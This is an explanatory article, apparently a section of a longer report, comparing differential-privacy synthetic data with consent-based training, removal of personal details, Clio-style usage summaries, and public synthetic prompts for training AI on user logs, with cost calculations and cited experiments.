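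Apple's method resembles private evolution, but people's phones do the voting. A language model writes synthetic emails on many topics, such as an invitation to play tennis, and Apple sends embeddings of them to some devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics. Each device compares these with a few recent emails and reports the closest match through a system that adds noise. Apple learns which synthetic emails match most often but not which one matched on any particular device. It can then write variations on the most common matches, such as replacing tennis with football, and repeat the vote. In its post, Apple said it was using the method in beta software and would soon extend it to email summaries for users who had opted in.

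Apple also uses DP to find popular requests for Genmoji, its custom emoji. Devices report whether they have seen a particular fragment of a request, sometimes giving a random answer instead of the true one. Apple adds enough noise that it can't discover a term until hundreds of people have used it. This protects unusual requests well, but it would also hide a useful request made by only forty people.

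Microsoft researchers developed much of the technology, but *The Crossroads of Innovation and Privacy*, Microsoft's overview of their work, names no product that uses DP synthetic text. Microsoft's *News & features* page lists a DP synthetic dataset that the company released with the International Organization for Migration, but that dataset is about human trafficking, not what people type into Microsoft's products.

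### What OpenAI and Microsoft tell users

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, the company further trains ChatGPT on people's conversations unless they opt out. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* adds that this is the default for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts, but not for business and education plans or API developers. Authorised OpenAI staff may also access content to improve its models unless the user has opted out.

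Microsoft describes a similar policy for the older version of its consumer Copilot app. Unless users opt out, it trains on their conversations and uploaded files, and on Bing searches. It first removes names, phone numbers, addresses and other identifying details. It does not train on conversations from people under 18, people who are not signed in, or users in six countries, including Brazil and South Korea. A newer version of the app, with a separate privacy page, became available in August 2026.

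Microsoft argues in *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* that real interactions are more varied than other training data. It hopes its models will learn from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and pick up colloquial phrases and local references. Elsewhere it mentions trending topics. Private synthetic prompts are especially likely to lose ratings, local expressions and new topics, so replacing the log would mean giving up some of what Microsoft wants from it.

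Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft states that it trains only on DP synthetic prompts, and no other major chatbot developer appears to have said so either. A company might use the technique without announcing it, but wide use seems unlikely. In the July 2026 version of their survey, Ponomareva and colleagues write that adoption is not yet wide and that the field remains contentious even among experts. They cite interviews with researchers and data scientists who saw the appeal of wider access to data but worried that the noise would lead people to wrong conclusions.

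### Computing costs and reuse

Liu and colleagues trained the DP generators in *ContinuousBench* with batches 16 times as large as in ordinary fine-tuning, and used about 5.3 times as many hours on GPUs or similar chips. If each example takes roughly the same amount of computing, the DP generators trained for about a third as many steps.

Whether this is expensive depends on how many models use the output. Suppose one ordinary fine-tuning run costs 1 unit and a DP run costs 5.3. If *n* is the number of downstream models and *g* is the cost of generating the synthetic text, the totals are

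$$\text{raw log}=n,\qquad \text{direct DP}=5.3\,n,\qquad \text{synthetic}=5.3+g+n .$$

With *g* equal to 1, the synthetic method takes 8.3 units for two models, compared with 10.6 for direct DP training. For ten models, it takes 16.3 units, compared with 53 for direct DP training and 10 for ordinary training on the raw log. If all the models are the same size and each needs only one run, the synthetic method takes fewer units than direct DP training for two or more models, but always more than training on the log without privacy.

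Real projects need several runs because developers have to try different learning rates, clipping lengths and batch sizes. At 5.3 units each, 20 trials would use 106 units, far more than the final run. Kurakin and Ponomareva point out that training only a small add-on makes each trial faster, so developers can try more settings.

Microsoft reports that private evolution is up to 65.7 times faster than DP fine-tuning, measured in GPU hours. The figure appears to come from Xie and colleagues' experiment with 100,000 synthetic reviews. The advantage would shrink for a search company that wanted millions of queries.

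Releasing synthetic data once also saves staff time. Bie and Syed suggest that it can let many teams work on the same material without understanding DP. Those teams can use ordinary training software, even for models too large to train with DP. Kurakin and Ponomareva add that a company can keep synthetic data for a long time to monitor its systems, whereas keeping users' own words that long is harder to justify.

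Reuse has limits, because a synthetic log that is good for one purpose may be poor for another. Kurakin and Ponomareva consider high-quality private synthetic data much harder to produce than an accurate private classifier, partly because the data has to serve so many tasks. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend testing the data on its intended task, which each team has to do without being free to read the real queries. Live trials like Google's are one solution, but they reveal a problem only after it has affected some users.

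### How much data a company needs, and how often

A consumer chatbot can easily meet Ponomareva and colleagues' minimum of tens of thousands of privacy units. But the minimum could rule out fine-tuning for a business service that promises to protect each client company as a whole, since few services have tens of thousands of corporate clients. Hospitals that pool their records would have the same problem if each wanted all its patients' records protected as a single unit.

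Even a large log may contain too few examples of a particular subject. Yue and colleagues tested this by adding reviews that mentioned beautiful Van Gogh paintings in a restaurant to their 1.9 million Yelp reviews. A version of GPT-3 worded each added review differently, as if separate customers had written them. The table shows how many such reviews appeared in a synthetic collection about as large as the original.

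| Reviews added on the subject | Synthetic reviews, no DP | Synthetic reviews, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3,678 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 57,040 | 32,271 |

When a thousand reviews in the original data supported a subject, the private generator produced about a hundredth as many as an accurate copy would contain, but with ten thousand it produced three times too many. The generator was a version of GPT-2, and a modern model might do better, but the result suggests that a subject can go abruptly from almost absent to overrepresented.

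A search engine that must keep up with the news could have the same problem with a new subject that drew only 1,000 searches in its first week. It would also have to pay for a new DP training run with every update, and repeated releases from the same users' data weaken the total privacy guarantee. A company whose users ask similar questions every year, such as a tax adviser, would need far fewer updates.

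### Training on real conversations with permission

Real conversations contain the details that DP tends to remove, including new names, uncommon requests, ratings and second attempts. If a company trains on these conversations with users' permission but without DP, it gives up the mathematical limit on what a model can reveal about any one person. Staff may also read some of the text, and OpenAI warns users not to enter sensitive information they would not want reviewed or used.

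Opt-out training data includes conversations from people who never looked at the setting. Apple's opt-in approach gives users a clearer choice, but people who agree to share data may ask for different things from those who refuse. Microsoft's exclusions have a similar effect on its training data. For example, Copilot users in South Korea may make requests that are rare elsewhere, and the models cannot learn those requests from their conversations.

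### Removing personal details

Removing names and addresses costs little compared with training a DP generator. It keeps most of the useful text, and ratings and clicks can stay attached to their queries. But the remaining text can still identify someone, and researchers have found many personal details in chat data that others had already cleaned.

The software also misses personal details and flags text that isn't personal. Yue and colleagues first tried to use it to count the personal details in their synthetic reviews, but it made so many errors of both kinds that they planted known secrets instead. False alarms reduce the value of a search log because a filter that mistakes a product or a place for a person removes the word that makes the query useful.

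A query stripped of personal details still corresponds to one real query, so a company that keeps the account records can connect it to the person who typed it. Yue and colleagues note that a DP generator's output has no such one-to-one link. Removing personal details is probably more useful as an extra precaution than as a substitute for DP. Zhang and colleagues used it that way, running Google's standard detection software on their synthetic sentences in case a model had invented or repeated something sensitive.

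### Summaries of what people ask

Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, gives staff an overview of how people use the company's chatbot without requiring them to read the conversations. A language model extracts the main points of each conversation, and software groups similar conversations. The model then describes each group, with instructions to leave out private details, and the system drops groups with too few users.

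Clio can show a company what people ask for, including unexpected uses, but it does not provide a formal DP guarantee. Showing only groups that meet a fixed minimum number of users can still reveal something about an individual. Suppose the minimum is 50, and an attacker who can see the results creates 49 accounts that all ask about the same rare illness. If the group appears, somebody else must have asked about it. The attack would be harder in practice because a model decides how to group the conversations, and outsiders normally can't see the results. Adding noise to the counts, as Apple does with Genmoji, would limit what such an attacker could learn.

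A summary also leaves out the wording of individual requests, so a company cannot use it directly as training prompts. Staff or a language model can write prompts based on the summary, but the wording will then come from them rather than from users.

### Prompts written without the log

Public prompts and prompts written by a language model pose no new privacy risk to the people in the log, and they can be effective. In *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a public model to prepare training text for Gboard. The model selected web text on subjects people might discuss on their phones, rewrote articles as conversations, and invented chats such as messages to a family member. A small model pretrained on this text predicted the next word in real users' typing up to 22.8 per cent more accurately, in relative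 terms, than one pretrained on a standard public dataset.

The advantage became much smaller once the models had also trained on real typing under DP. Xu and Zhang report that final accuracy was only slightly higher, and that training on user data still improved the models significantly and remained critical for launching them. The public model had learned a good deal about how people write on phones, but the keyboard models still learned things from users' typing that the public model had not supplied.

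Microsoft trained its small language model Phi-3 on selected web pages and model-written text, without needing personal data. It warns that artificial data can miss many of the situations in which people use a product and sometimes make later models less accurate or more biased. Model-written prompts may still be the best choice for a company that has no log, or one too small for private training.
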